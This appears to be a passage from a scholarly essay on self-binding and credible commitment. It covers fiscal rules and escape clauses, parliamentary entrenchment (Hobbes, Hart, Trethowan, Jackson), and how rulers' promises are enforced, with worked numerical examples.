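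People who disagree about a right can sometimes agree about who has a motive to get it wrong. A citizen may think a ruling wrong and still accept that politicians facing re-election were badly placed to decide the question. Kis's argument succeeds on this point, so disagreement alone doesn't defeat every limit on majorities.

He is less convincing about actual courts. His argument assumes that judges are as public-spirited as everyone else, and he concedes that only evidence from many democracies could show whether judicial review produces better decisions about rights. But politicians usually choose the judges, and judges may share the majority's prejudices. His argument also doesn't support permanent rules. Half of his defence rests on control, so it can't justify a clause that nobody may amend, or a rule that AI systems would enforce for ever. He doesn't claim that founders know more than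 their successors, and on many subjects founders will know less because they can't foresee later events.

### What a rule costs when there is news

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study this problem by adding news to a model of temptation like Strotz's. Someone has a fixed sum to divide between spending now, $c$, and saving, $k$. Before spending, they learn $\theta$, which measures how much they need the money now. Judged in advance, the best choice maximises

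$$\theta U(c)+W(k)$$

where $U$ and $W$ are the satisfaction from spending and from saving. When the time comes, the person instead maximises

$$\theta U(c)+\beta W(k)$$

where $\beta$ is below 1 if they are tempted, and lower the stronger the temptation. Their only means of control is to decide beforehand which choices to leave open. If an outsider could observe $\theta$, the person could sign a contract stating what to do in each case, and there would be no trade-off. The difficulty is that only the tempted self sees the news. The same mathematics describes a society writing a fiscal constitution for a government that is too fond of public spending.

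Whether a fixed spending limit does more good than harm depends on how likely emergencies are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country can either fix spending at the level that suits an ordinary year or leave its government free to choose. A free government overspends, so the country loses 10 in an ordinary year and 5 in an emergency, when more of the extra money does some good. The limit prevents this loss, but in an emergency it blocks aid worth 40. If the chance of an emergency in any year is 10%, the country loses an average of 4 a year with the limit and 9.5 without it. If the chance is 30%, it loses 12 with the limit and 8.5 without it. Above about 22%, the limit is the worse choice, even though the government is just as prone to overspend. Founders who write a rule for the next fifty years have to guess this probability and may get it wrong.

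Some rules are better than these two extremes. Amador and colleagues looked for the best set of spending choices to leave open. They found that if need has an upper limit, the best set always includes a ceiling on spending. Suppose need ranges from 1 to 3 and $\beta$ is one half. A government facing a need of 2 then wants to spend what an untempted government would spend at a need of 4, which can't occur. Every government with a need above 1.5 wants to spend more than any possible emergency could justify, so the best rule holds them all to the same amount. The worst disaster therefore gets no more money than a moderate one. If the probabilities of different levels of need meet a fairly mild condition, the best rule is just a ceiling, and the ceiling is lower when temptation is stronger.

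The result changes if there is no upper limit to how bad emergencies can get. In a footnote, Amador and colleagues consider a Pareto distribution, in which extreme events are rare but not vanishingly so. With $\beta$ at one half, the best rule allows no discretion if emergencies above any given size are at least four times as common as those above twice that size. If the ratio is less than four, the best rule is to have no limit. Someone who can't tell which case applies has a good reason to hesitate before making a rule permanent.

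### Who decides that it is an emergency?

An escape clause, which releases the promiser under stated conditions, can avoid much of this trade-off if somebody else can check the conditions. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add to the model a costly audit that reveals the government's true need. Auditing every government is never worth the cost, but if the audit is cheap enough, the best rule lets a government spend freely up to a threshold. A government that needs much more can ask for an audit and then spend whatever the audit justifies. Auditing the largest claims also stops governments with smaller needs from gaining by exaggerating.

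When audits cost more, it can be better to audit only mid-sized claims and leave the largest unchecked. But that works only if the rule-maker can commit to allowing spending it will later know is wasteful. Halac and Yared find that without this commitment, a threshold with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile.

The table adds escape clauses to the earlier example. An audit costs 3, and if a false claim succeeds, the government can overspend as if it were not bound. The figures are average yearly costs to the country.

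| Rule | 10% chance of emergency | 30% chance of emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit with no exit | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| No limit | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Exit if a reliable outsider confirms the emergency | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Exit if an outsider confirms it, but half of false claims succeed | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Exit whenever the government declares an emergency | 9.5 | 8.5 |

An emergency exception works far better than either a limit without exceptions or no limit at all if a reliable outsider judges whether the emergency is real. If the government judges its own claim, the country might as well have no limit. If the outsider is unreliable, the government claims an emergency every year, whether or not there is one. The exception then does more harm than good when emergencies are rare, but is better than both alternatives when they are common.

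A promiser who decides when its own promise stops applying may sincerely believe that it has been released. If Ulysses could have freed himself by declaring that circumstances had changed, he would probably have believed it once he heard the song. Vague wording makes this easier. Until 2010, Germany's fiscal rule allowed extra borrowing to correct a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could describe many ordinary recessions. The later version, which Halac and Yared quote, requires a natural disaster or unusual emergency that is outside the government's control and seriously affects its finances. Parliament must also approve the exit and a plan for repaying the money. Requiring the emergency to be outside the government's control prevents the government from releasing itself by causing one. Parliament's approval is a weaker check, since the government normally has a majority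 there. Some AI developers' safety policies raise the same problem, because the developer decides whether a rival's behaviour has released it from its commitments.

If nobody can check the claim, the rule can allow people to leave but make it harder, as the addiction clinic in Denver did with its two weeks' notice. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, study governments that can break a deficit limit but suffer a penalty if they do. The penalty hurts the public too. Under certain assumptions about the likely shocks, the best rule is a single limit with the harshest available penalty for any breach. If the available penalties are weak and severe shocks are fairly unlikely, the best rule is one that governments will sometimes break. According to International Monetary Fund figures that Halac and Yared cite, governments comply with their fiscal limits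 only about half the time. Some of those breaches may have been justified despite the penalty, but we can't tell how many from the compliance rate.

Delayed penalties deter short-sighted governments less than immediate penalties do, and the same is true of short-sighted people. A government may also expect its successors to face the penalty. Those successors may break the rule too. Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, and the next administration kept ignoring it despite criticism that this was irresponsible.

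## Can a legislature make a rule that it cannot repeal?

Chile's government had to break its fiscal rule to escape it. A legislature can often escape its own rule more easily, by repealing it. Thomas Hobbes thought such a rule doesn't bind its maker even before the repeal. In chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, isn't subject to the laws of the state, because he can repeal any law that troubles him, and someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already. Hobbes concludes that nobody can bind himself, because "he that can bind, can release".

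The British Parliament seemed to prove him right in 1716. An act of 1694 had limited each parliament to three years, but the sitting members raised the limit to seven and applied it to themselves.

Hobbes's argument works best for a king who can change the law by speaking. An assembly has to pass a bill, and until it does, courts and officials apply the old law. Like the Denver clinic's two weeks' notice, this delay can outlast the temptation. Hobbes also assumes that a sovereign always keeps the power to release himself. That is the point in dispute, because a sovereign who can do anything might be able to give up some of his power for good.

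### Hart's two kinds of unlimited power

Philosophers have long asked whether God could make a stone too heavy for God to lift. Either answer leaves something God can't do. In *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, the legal scholar David Law (2005) applies the puzzle to lawmakers. A parliament that can pass any law should be able to pass one that no later parliament can repeal. But if it did, its successors would no longer have unlimited power to make law.

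The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart offered a solution to this paradox in *The Concept of Law* (1961) by distinguishing two kinds of power. A parliament with *continuing* power can pass any law at any time, except one that would permanently reduce its own power or that of its successors. A parliament with *self-embracing* power can also limit itself, but it can give up any particular power only once, because afterwards it no longer has that power. Each idea seems consistent by itself, and the paradox comes from wanting both at once. Hart thought that we can't work out by logic which kind of power a particular parliament has, because it depends on what the country's courts and officials accept.

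British courts have accepted that Parliament keeps the power to repeal its earlier acts. In 2005, Law wrote that Parliament couldn't commit the country to staying in the European Union, because British courts would accept a later act withdrawing from it. Parliament later legislated to withdraw, and Britain left in 2020.

The philosopher Peter Suber points out in *Omnipotence and Immutability* that unchangeable rules are possible under both of Hart's readings. A parliament with continuing power has one unchangeable rule, that it can't limit itself. A parliament with self-embracing power starts with no such rules but can create them. Hart allowed that a parliament with continuing power may make repeal difficult by requiring its successors to follow a slower or stricter procedure, provided that they can still repeal the law.

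### Kinds of entrenchment clause

An entrenchment clause is a legal provision that is harder to change than ordinary law, or that its makers have declared unchangeable. Suber calls entrenchment incomplete if it makes change harder and complete if it forbids change. These examples run roughly from weaker to stronger.

| Place and date | What the clause protects | What a later majority must do | Does it expressly protect itself? |
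|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, 1929 | The upper house of parliament | Wait at least two months, then win a referendum | Yes |
| South Africa, 1909 | Voting rights in the Cape regardless of race, and the equal status of English and Dutch | Win two-thirds of both houses sitting together | Yes |
| New Mexico, 1911 | The section on how to amend the constitution | Call a constitutional convention | No |
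| United States, 1787 | Each state's equal vote in the Senate | Get the consent of the state that would lose out | No |
| Germany, 1949 | Human dignity, democracy and the federal system | No amendment is allowed | No |

Article V of the US Constitution combines several of these devices. Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote of both houses, and three-quarters of the states must ratify it, so thirteen of the fifty can block it. Until 1808 the article also forbade amendments to two clauses, one of which protected the slave trade. No state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, which comes close to an absolute ban because a small state has little reason to agree.

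Article 79 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, allows most amendments by a two-thirds vote of both chambers. But its third paragraph forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy, the country's division into states, or the states' participation in lawmaking. The drafters remembered 1933, when the German parliament used a two-thirds vote to hand its lawmaking power to Hitler's government. The ban can still end, because under Article 146 the Basic Law lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

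The same high threshold can be a minor obstacle to changing one rule and almost a ban on changing another. Suber imagines a constitution that permits slavery in one article, protects religious freedom in another, and requires 80% of voters to approve the repeal of either. Voters would still repeal the slavery article, but the protection of religious freedom would be nearly permanent. A court that allows legislatures to make rules difficult to repeal, but not permanent, would struggle to classify the 80% requirement.

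### The two-step escape

An ordinary majority can repeal many entrenchment clauses, including Poland's two-thirds rule for overruling its constitutional court. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) gives the example of a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later majority of 55% can't lift the ban directly, but it can repeal the two-thirds requirement by ordinary vote and then lift the ban the same way. Adding a clause to protect the two-thirds requirement doesn't help, because the majority can repeal that clause first.

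Drafters can block this escape with a clause that covers itself. The bicycle law could require a two-thirds vote to repeal either the ban or the two-thirds requirement. Lawyers who write company charters usually do this, according to Suber, but constitution-writers do so less often. Article V doesn't expressly protect its own Senate clause, so one amendment could arguably delete the clause and a later amendment could take away a state's equal vote. Posner and Vermeule reject this reading because the small states wanted reassurance in 1787, and a clause that an ordinary amendment could delete would have given them none. Most German constitutional lawyers similarly think that parliament can't remove the ban in Article 79(3), although the ban doesn't mention itself.

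New Mexico's attorney general came to the opposite conclusion about that state's clause, according to Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*. The state constitution required a convention to change the section on amendments, but in 1970 the attorney general advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal this requirement. Attempts to repeal it in 1965, 1970 and 1971 all failed.

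A later majority can also work around the protected law without repealing it. In the bicycle example, Posner and Vermeule suggest that the majority could fine any police officer who tickets a cyclist, give ticketed cyclists a tax cut, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". They don't think this makes entrenchment impossible, because courts also have to recognise disguised violations of ordinary laws and constitutions. This seems right, but even a well-drafted clause then needs an interpreter who isn't on the majority's side.

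### Trethowan and the New South Wales referendum

In 1931 a court had to decide whether a self-protecting clause works. The parliament of New South Wales had an appointed upper house, the Legislative Council, which the Labor Party wanted to abolish. In 1929 a conservative majority added section 7A to the state constitution, which required any bill to abolish the Council to win a referendum held at least two months after both houses passed it. Subsection 6 applied the same procedure to any bill to repeal section 7A. The clause mainly restrained the conservatives' opponents, much as Elster would expect. The government had not held a referendum itself before requiring its successors to hold one.

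Labor won the 1930 election. Both houses then passed one bill to repeal section 7A and another to abolish the Council, and ministers planned to send them for royal assent without a referendum. Two members of the Council sued. In *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v. Trethowan* (1931), the ministers' lawyer argued that one parliament can't bind the next. He was willing to accept the referendum requirement as long as parliament could repeal it by an ordinary vote, which would in effect have let parliament repeal the requirement first and then abolish the Council without a referendum. He objected to subsection 6 because it restricted parliament's right to change its mind.

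The High Court of Australia ruled against him by three votes to two. In 1932 the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal, upheld the decision. The High Court majority relied on the Colonial Laws Validity Act, a British statute of 1865 that let colonial legislatures change their own constitutions and powers, but only in the "manner and form" that existing law required. Section 7A was one of those requirements, so the ministers had to follow it. George Rich, one of the majority judges, added that voters had become part of the legislature for the purpose of abolishing the Council, so the two houses and the governor could no longer abolish it by themselves.

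The parliament of New South Wales was subordinate to the British one, which had ordered it to follow its own procedures, so the case doesn't quite show that procedural limits bind even a supreme parliament, as Suber thinks it does. Hobbes would probably have accepted the result, since he said only that someone bound to himself alone isn't bound. The clause did protect the Council. Voters rejected abolition in a referendum held by a later government in 1961, and the Council still exists.

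### Jackson and the Parliament Acts

The British Parliament has no legislature above it, so its attempts to change its own procedure are a better test of Hobbes's argument. An act of Parliament normally needs the consent of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the monarch. The Parliament Act 1911 let the Commons pass most bills without the Lords after a delay of two years. In 1949 the Commons used this procedure to pass an act amending the 1911 act. The amendment cut the delay to one year, spread over two parliamentary sessions instead of three, according to a UK Parliament background note.

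The Commons used the shorter procedure in 2004 to ban hunting with dogs. In *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005), people with an interest in fox-hunting argued that the ban was invalid because the 1949 act was. The Lords had never consented to that act, and the challengers said that the Commons couldn't use a power under the 1911 act to enlarge that power. At an earlier stage of the case, *Regina on the Application of Jackson and others v HM Attorney General*, the Court of Appeal found from parliamentary debates of the time that members had understood that they could use the 1911 act to shorten its own delay. Nine judges of the House of Lords, then also the highest court, unanimously upheld both the 1949 act and the hunting ban.

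The judges also discussed whether the Commons could use the 1911 act in two steps to postpone an election without the Lords' consent, which nobody had tried. The Commons can't use the act to extend a parliament beyond five years, but it might use it first to delete that exception and then to postpone the election. Lord Nicholls thought this was illegal, because a ban on doing something in one step implied a ban on doing it in two. Lord Bingham disagreed, because nothing in the act expressly protected the exception. Most of the judges resisted Bingham's conclusion, but *The definition of Parliament after Jackson* finds that the logic of the case supports it, and that those judges never fully explained why it was wrong.

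The case didn't decide whether Parliament can make it harder for its successors to legislate, because the 1911 and 1949 acts had made it easier. Baroness Hale suggested that if Parliament could do without the consent of the Lords, it might also be able to require a referendum or a larger majority for certain laws. The constitutional lawyer Ian Loveland has since written an imaginary Supreme Court judgment in which the judges uphold a statute entrenching Brexit, even though a later parliament has passed an ordinary act to repeal it.

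### Can an amendment clause amend itself?

In 1949 the Commons used a lawmaking procedure to change that same procedure. The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought that such a change was logically impossible. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out a simplified version of his argument. Suppose that a constitution allows amendments by a two-thirds vote, and that lawmakers use such a vote to raise the threshold to three-quarters:

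1. An amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds vote for it.
2. Two-thirds have voted for a new rule that replaces the old one.
3. Therefore, an amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters vote for it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, from which it is supposed to follow. An obvious reply is that the old rule stops applying when the new one takes effect. Ross answered that this only prevents both rules from being law at the same time, and that the new rule would still get its authority from a rule it contradicts. His own solution was an unwritten higher rule that authorises the change, but nobody could ever change that higher rule.

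Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, accepts that using an amendment clause to change itself involves a contradiction but denies that this makes the amendment unlawful. Of the 50 American states, 47 have used their amendment clauses this way, and lawyers don't find it controversial. Suber thinks laws are valid because people and officials accept them in practice, not because someone can deduce them from earlier laws. If every valid law needed an earlier and higher one, no legal system could have started.

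Suber also rejects Hart's solution because, he argues, permission to contradict a rule doesn't remove the contradiction. He may be dismissing it too quickly, since the contradiction seems to disappear in ordinary cases if we read the old clause as applying only until lawmakers use it to adopt a replacement. But this reading doesn't help with a clause written to last forever, because such a clause doesn't provide for a replacement.

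On Suber's account, a permanent clause depends on later generations accepting it. If they and their officials treat its repeal as valid, the repeal is valid, whatever the clause said. But acceptance can also keep a clause in force. If German judges refuse to recognise an amendment that violates Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, and other officials follow them, the article's ban on such amendments is effective.

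### Should ordinary laws bind later legislatures?

American courts have generally held that a legislature may not entrench an ordinary statute. Ohio's legislature, for example, declared that the town of Canfield was "permanently established" as the seat of its county. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1879 that the declaration couldn't bind later legislatures.

Posner and Vermeule think that courts should abandon the rule against entrenchment, because entrenchment would let governments make promises that others could rely on. Lenders might accept a lower interest rate if only a supermajority could cancel the debt. A country that wanted to warn its rivals could entrench a large military budget instead of stationing troops abroad, and later majorities might prefer that too. Members of Congress might agree that some military bases must close, but each expect to fight for the one in their own district.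 They could bind themselves to the closures before the pressure begins.

They also argue that legislatures already bind their successors in other ways. The legislature in the bicycle example could replace the park's smooth paths with gravel instead of entrenching its ban. A later majority that wanted cyclists back would then have to pay for new paths. They ask why the two-thirds requirement should be illegal if the gravel is legal. One answer is that a simple majority can remove the gravel if it is willing to pay, but it can't pass a bill that needs two-thirds, however much it spends. The earlier legislature also has to pay for the gravel, whereas an entrenchment clause costs it almost nothing.

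There is also a constitutional objection. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes a 1995 article in which the law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argue that a binding ban on tax increases would work exactly like a constitutional amendment. Since Congress can't amend the Constitution by ordinary legislation, it can't pass such a ban. Posner and Vermeule reply that an entrenched statute is weaker than an amendment, because it can't give Congress new powers or take away constitutional rights, and an amendment can override it. They are right about the difference, but a later majority that wanted to raise taxes would still need either the supermajority named in the statute or a constitutional amendment.

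In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) argue against Posner and Vermeule that the Constitution's original meaning forbids entrenched statutes. They rely partly on early comments by James Madison. Madison's writings don't clearly support either side, though, since Posner and Vermeule cite a letter in which he listed laws that a legislature can't revoke as a separate category.

Rappaport and McGinnis also propose that lawmakers should generally entrench a measure only if they pass it by the same supermajority that its repeal would require. The 51% of framers in Elster's property example would then have needed 67% to pass their clause, so they would have had to win over some of the people they wanted to restrain. Rappaport and McGinnis think that broader support would also produce better laws, which would compensate for the danger of making them hard to repeal. The requirement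 would stop a narrow majority from entrenching its preferences just before it shrinks, but a large majority could still entrench a shared prejudice.

Banning entrenched statutes wouldn't stop politicians from trying to keep their influence after they lose their majority. Levinson and Sachs (2015) point out that lawyers condemn formal entrenchment while politicians achieve similar results by other means, such as changing who is allowed to vote or moving decisions to courts and international bodies.

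### What a ruling can settle

Courts can decide which laws are valid, but they depend on other people to act on their rulings. Posner and Vermeule argue that a legislature acts illegally if it violates an entrenched statute, but they take no position on whether courts should enforce the statute. In New South Wales, ministers accepted the ruling against them, though nothing in section 7A could have forced them to.

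Two attorneys general of New Mexico had concluded that the legislature could propose constitutional amendments only in odd-numbered years, but legislators proposed eight in 1970. According to Suber, the attorney general stood by his opinion but doubted that a court would strike down the amendments if voters ratified them.

South Africa's government complied with the procedure and still defeated its purpose. In the early 1950s it wanted to take mixed-race voters in the Cape off the common electoral roll. The constitution of 1909, a British statute, required a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together, but parliament passed the measure by simple majorities. The government argued that the statute could no longer limit parliament because South Africa was now independent of Britain. In *Harris v Dönges* (1952), the country's highest court rejected the argument and struck down the law. Suber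 recounts that the government then packed parliament with supporters until it had the two-thirds it needed. It removed the voters from the roll in 1956, using the required procedure.

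## Why does a promise by the powerful need an outside enforcer?

South Africa's government obeyed the court in 1952 but later removed the voters from the roll anyway, because nobody who objected could impose consequences serious enough to deter it. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible. Power holders can seldom make a breach impossible, so most of their promises depend on whether a breach would hurt them more than it would help them.

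### The price of breaking a promise

Suppose that a ruler has promised foreign merchants not to seize their goods. Let $G$ be what he would gain by seizing them, $L$ the penalty if somebody punishes him, and $q$ the chance that somebody does. Let $V$ be the value to him of the future trade he would lose. Leaving his conscience aside for now, he keeps his word when

$$G \le qL + V$$

The table applies this to one ruler at two times, using invented numbers. In the later period, the warehouses are fuller, his army is strong enough to deter most people from punishing him, and he has other sources of income.

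| | Gain $G$ | Chance of penalty $q$ | Penalty $L$ | Future trade $V$ | Cost of breach $qL+V$ | Keeps promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 0.8 | 150 | 90 | 210 | Yes |
| Later | 1,000 | 0.1 | 150 | 9 | 24 | No |

Either change alone would have been enough to break the promise. The original deterrents, worth 210, couldn't have protected goods worth 1,000, and the later ones, worth 24, couldn't have protected even the original goods, worth 100. A bigger fine wouldn't help much, because with only a 10% chance that anyone imposes it, the fine would have to be at least 9,910.

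The value of future trade to a ruler depends on his patience as well as on how useful the merchants are to him. If trade brings him 10 a year, starting next year, and he values each year at nine-tenths of the one before, it is worth 90 in total. That total falls to 9 if the merchants become a tenth as useful. It would also fall to about 9 if he instead started to value each year at slightly less than half of the one before, as he might if he doubted he would survive. Law points out that the threat of losing future cooperation hasn't always stopped rulers from breaking their word, particularly when the regime's survival was at stake.

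A merchant deciding whether to build a warehouse has to consider whether the ruler will still keep his promise years later. If the merchant expects the ruler to become so strong that the penalties that deter him today no longer will, he won't build, even though the ruler means what he says and currently has every reason to keep his promise. The ruler therefore loses business today because of what he will be able to do in the future. This change in relative strength is called a power shift.

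A promise can also fail today because people foresee that the ruler will become too strong to punish. Suppose the chance of a penalty today is 0.6 instead of 0.8. The expected penalty is then 90, and the ruler needs some future trade to keep him honest. If everyone knows the year in which he will become too strong, no merchant will come that year. Keeping his promise the year before would therefore earn him nothing, so he will steal that year too, and the merchants will stay away. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. Uncertainty about the date weakens this effect. If there is a 20% chance each year that the ruler becomes too strong, future trade is still worth about 26 and he keeps his promise. If the chance is 50%, future trade is worth about 8, and the total of 98 is just too little to keep him honest.

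### Who enforces the enforcer?

The ruler might try to reassure the merchants by appointing a judge to fine him. But if he can dismiss the judge, the fine can't cost him more than the dismissal would. Let $D$ be the cost of getting rid of the enforcer, and suppose that doing so removes any risk of the penalty. The condition becomes

$$G \le \min(qL, D) + V$$

If dismissing the judge costs 5, the ruler in the first row of the table faces a total cost of 95, and so takes the 100 even though the official fine is still 150 and the judge may be honest.

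The law professor Daryl Levinson argues in *Parchment and Politics* (2011) that lawyers, who often credit courts with holding governments to their constitutions, still have to explain why governments obey the courts. He quotes Matthew Stephenson, who wondered why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". In 1801 the outgoing Federalist Party in the United States tried to keep its influence by filling the courts with its own judges. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans then repealed the act that created the new judgeships, began impeaching Federalist judges, and intimidated the Supreme Court into avoiding conflict.

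The alternative is an enforcer too strong to dismiss, but such an enforcer is a new power holder. An army that can stop a king from robbing merchants can also rob them, and then somebody has to restrain the army. Law makes a similar point about England after 1688, where the power to break commitments moved from the Crown to Parliament. Adding enforcers doesn't solve the problem if each needs a stronger one above it.

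People who are each weaker than a ruler may still be able to enforce his promises if they watch one another. Together they may be able to punish him, and also anyone who refuses to help. Three well-known models show how citizens, merchants and a ruler's own supporters might do this.

### Citizens who agree on a line

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) treats policing rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose a country has two groups, farmers and miners, and the ruler takes 30 from the farmers and gives 5 of it to the miners. Each group loses 10 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both take part. If the farmers resist alone, they lose another 10 for nothing. The miners would have to lose 10 and give up their 5 to help people they may not like.

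The miners have a reason to help if they expect to be robbed next. Suppose that without mutual protection each group has an even chance each year of losing 30 or receiving 5, an average loss of 12.5 a year. At the discount rate used above, the expected losses have a present value of about 112, far more than the 15 the miners would lose by helping the farmers now. But the miners will help only if they expect the farmers to resist as well and to help them later. If each group expects the other to stay at home, neither will resist, and the ruler can rob them in turn.

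Citizens also need to agree on what counts as robbery. Farmers may regard a grain tax as theft while miners think it is fair. In Weingast's account, citizens struggle to settle such differences on their own, so a constitution or a public agreement can help by fixing a line in advance. If everyone knows where the line is, each person can expect others to react when the ruler crosses it. A vague limit, such as the German fiscal rule that applied until 2010, works less well because people can honestly disagree about whether anyone has broken it.

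The enforcer here is inside the country but outside the ruler's control. The ruler respects the line because he expects to lose his position if he doesn't, so no higher authority is needed. But he can try to prevent people from learning what others think, or offer one group enough to make it abandon the rest. If he offered the miners 120 for their silence instead of 5, they would do better to accept, assuming he could afford it and would really pay.

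### Merchants who boycott together

Medieval rulers had to persuade foreign merchants that they wouldn't rob them or let others do so. Around 1241, for instance, a dispute over a loan in Boston, England, ended with English traders beating and robbing the Flemish merchants in the town. A mistreated merchant could refuse to come back. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in 1994 that this threat was too weak once trade had grown, and that merchant guilds made it stronger. Greif's chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* gives the model and the history.

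In the model, $x$ merchants bring goods worth $f(x)$ to a city each year. Trade grows with the number of merchants up to a peak, where one more merchant adds almost nothing. If $f(x)=x(200-x)$, trade peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants. The city takes 10% of trade in tax and spends 5% on protecting and serving merchants. If it stops protecting one merchant, it saves 5. If he never returns, total trade falls only to 9,999, because the others take over nearly all his business. The city then loses 0.05 a year, worth 0.45 over the future, so it gains more by cheating him than it loses.

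A boycott by a cheated merchant's friends doesn't help much. If two of them join him in staying away, the city loses about 4, which is still less than it saved by cheating him. In Greif's model with a very large number of small merchants, a boycott by the victims plus any fixed number of others per victim can't protect everyone at the peak of trade. But if all 100 merchants leave, the city loses 500 a year, worth 4,500, and even cheating every one of them would save it only 500. A guild can make this threat by finding out about abuses and telling every merchant when to stop trading.

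A boycott, though, gives merchants a strong incentive to break it. If only ten merchants still come to the city, an eleventh would add 179 to its trade. Cheating him would save the city about 9 but cost it about 80 in future revenue, so he can trust the city as long as the others stay away. Greif argues that guilds therefore also needed some power over their own members. Many controlled valuable trading rights in their home towns, which a merchant could lose by disobeying.

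The German merchants in Bruges learned this slowly. In 1280 they joined other foreign traders in leaving the city, and they returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored those of the Germans, whose local office had little control over traders back home. In 1284 German towns imposed an embargo on Norway, and when Bremen refused to take part, the other towns expelled its merchants from all their offices abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans embargoed Bruges on their own and succeeded. When they imposed another embargo in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges, but Cologne refused them. The settlement of 1360 set out the merchants' rights in great detail so that neither side could interpret them to suit itself.

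This sequence fits the model well, since Bruges changed its behaviour after the Germans became better at acting together, but it doesn't prove that the guilds had to punish their own members. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) revises the model so that guilds must restrict their membership but don't have to force members to observe an embargo. Both versions need a group that can withhold something the ruler wants and can't easily get elsewhere, so the merchants couldn't have bound a city that no longer needed their trade.

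### A ruler who needs a court

Rulers also make promises to the people who fight for them. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Roger Myerson (2008) studies a leader who recruits captains by promising to pay them after victory. Once he has won, he has peace until the next challenger appears, and he is tempted to keep all the revenue. Captains who foresee this won't fight for him.

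Myerson compares three kinds of leader. An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so if he cheats one, the rest don't find out. A leader with a *weak court* lets his captains meet, and if he cheats any of them, they all refuse to support him against the next challenger. A *strong court* can bring him down at once.

In Myerson's example, the ruler's revenue is 90 a year, a challenger appears every five years on average, and fighting costs each captain 5. If both sides have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning, and each captain needs a promise of 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. The ruler then owes his captains 75 a year and keeps 15. Allowing for the chance of defeat and a discount rate of 5%, his position is worth 100 if he pays.

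| Kind of court | Value to ruler if he pays | Value to ruler if he cheats | Can he recruit 30 captains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 360 | No |
| Strong | 100 | 0 | Yes |

With a weak court, the ruler can keep the whole 90 a year until the next challenge, which is worth 360, and nobody will believe that he would give this up for 100. Myerson finds that a leader with a weak court can't recruit anyone against rivals with more than about 16 captains, and that the limit for an absolute leader is about 12. The leader with a strong court goes into battle with an even chance of winning a position worth 100, while the other two have no captains and so no chance of winning. An ambitious leader therefore has a selfish reason to give his supporters the power to remove him.

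This comes closer to self-binding than most of Elster's constitutional examples, because the leader accepts a limit on his own conduct and benefits from it. It may not do much for anyone else, since the captains protect one another's pay but the ruler can still rob people they regard as outsiders. Myerson suggests that a formal constitution restrains a ruler when his supporters would treat a violation of it as if he had cheated one of them. A ruler who has spent years promising to obey the constitution gives them more reason to do so.

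The court also has to control recruitment. Myerson points out that a leader who could always find new supporters would have no incentive to pay the old ones. The same would be true of a leader who could replace them with machines.

### Why the powerful can't sell their power

A bad ruler sometimes costs a country so much that it could afford to pay him to leave. Suppose he takes 30 a year from an economy that produces 100 but would produce 200 without him. The citizens could give him 50 a year to retire, and everyone would be better off. The economist Daron Acemoglu explained in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that such deals fail because no outsider can hold either side to them. The ruler won't give up power first, because the citizens would then have no reason to keep paying, and the citizens won't pay first, because he could take the money and stay.

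*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment that tested this idea with volunteers. Groups reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some players could make commitments and even when players had to redistribute power to use them. The experimenters enforced any commitments the players made, so the results are good evidence that commitment is valuable but don't show who would enforce it outside the laboratory.

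Levinson lists war as another consequence of this problem. Suppose that two states dispute an income of 100 a year for ten years, and that a war would reduce it to 80. Each has an even chance of winning today, but from next year one state's chance will fall to 10%. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 400 in total. If it waits, it could force the other state to give it only about 8 a year after the first year, so even if it received the entire 100 this year, it would end up with 172. If the rising state promised it 45 a year, the declining state would get 450 and the rising state would keep 550. Both would prefer this to war, from which each can expect 400, but the rising state can't make the promise believable, so the declining state attacks while the odds are still even.

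The powerful can sometimes hand over some power instead of making a promise. Levinson cites Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that Britain's elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century because poor people wouldn't have believed a promise of future redistribution. Once the poor could vote, they could demand redistribution. Levinson asks why it should be harder for the elites to take back the vote than to take back the money. His question applies to any institution that is supposed to make a promise secure.

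### Why constitutions hold at all

James Madison called written rights "parchment barriers" because he thought they would fail whenever a majority strongly opposed them. If a rebellion frightened the public into wanting to detain people without trial, he wrote, "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure". He trusted the structure of government more, such as separate branches and elections. But that structure is also set out in writing, and Levinson complains that neither Madison nor most modern social scientists explained why it should last longer than the rights.

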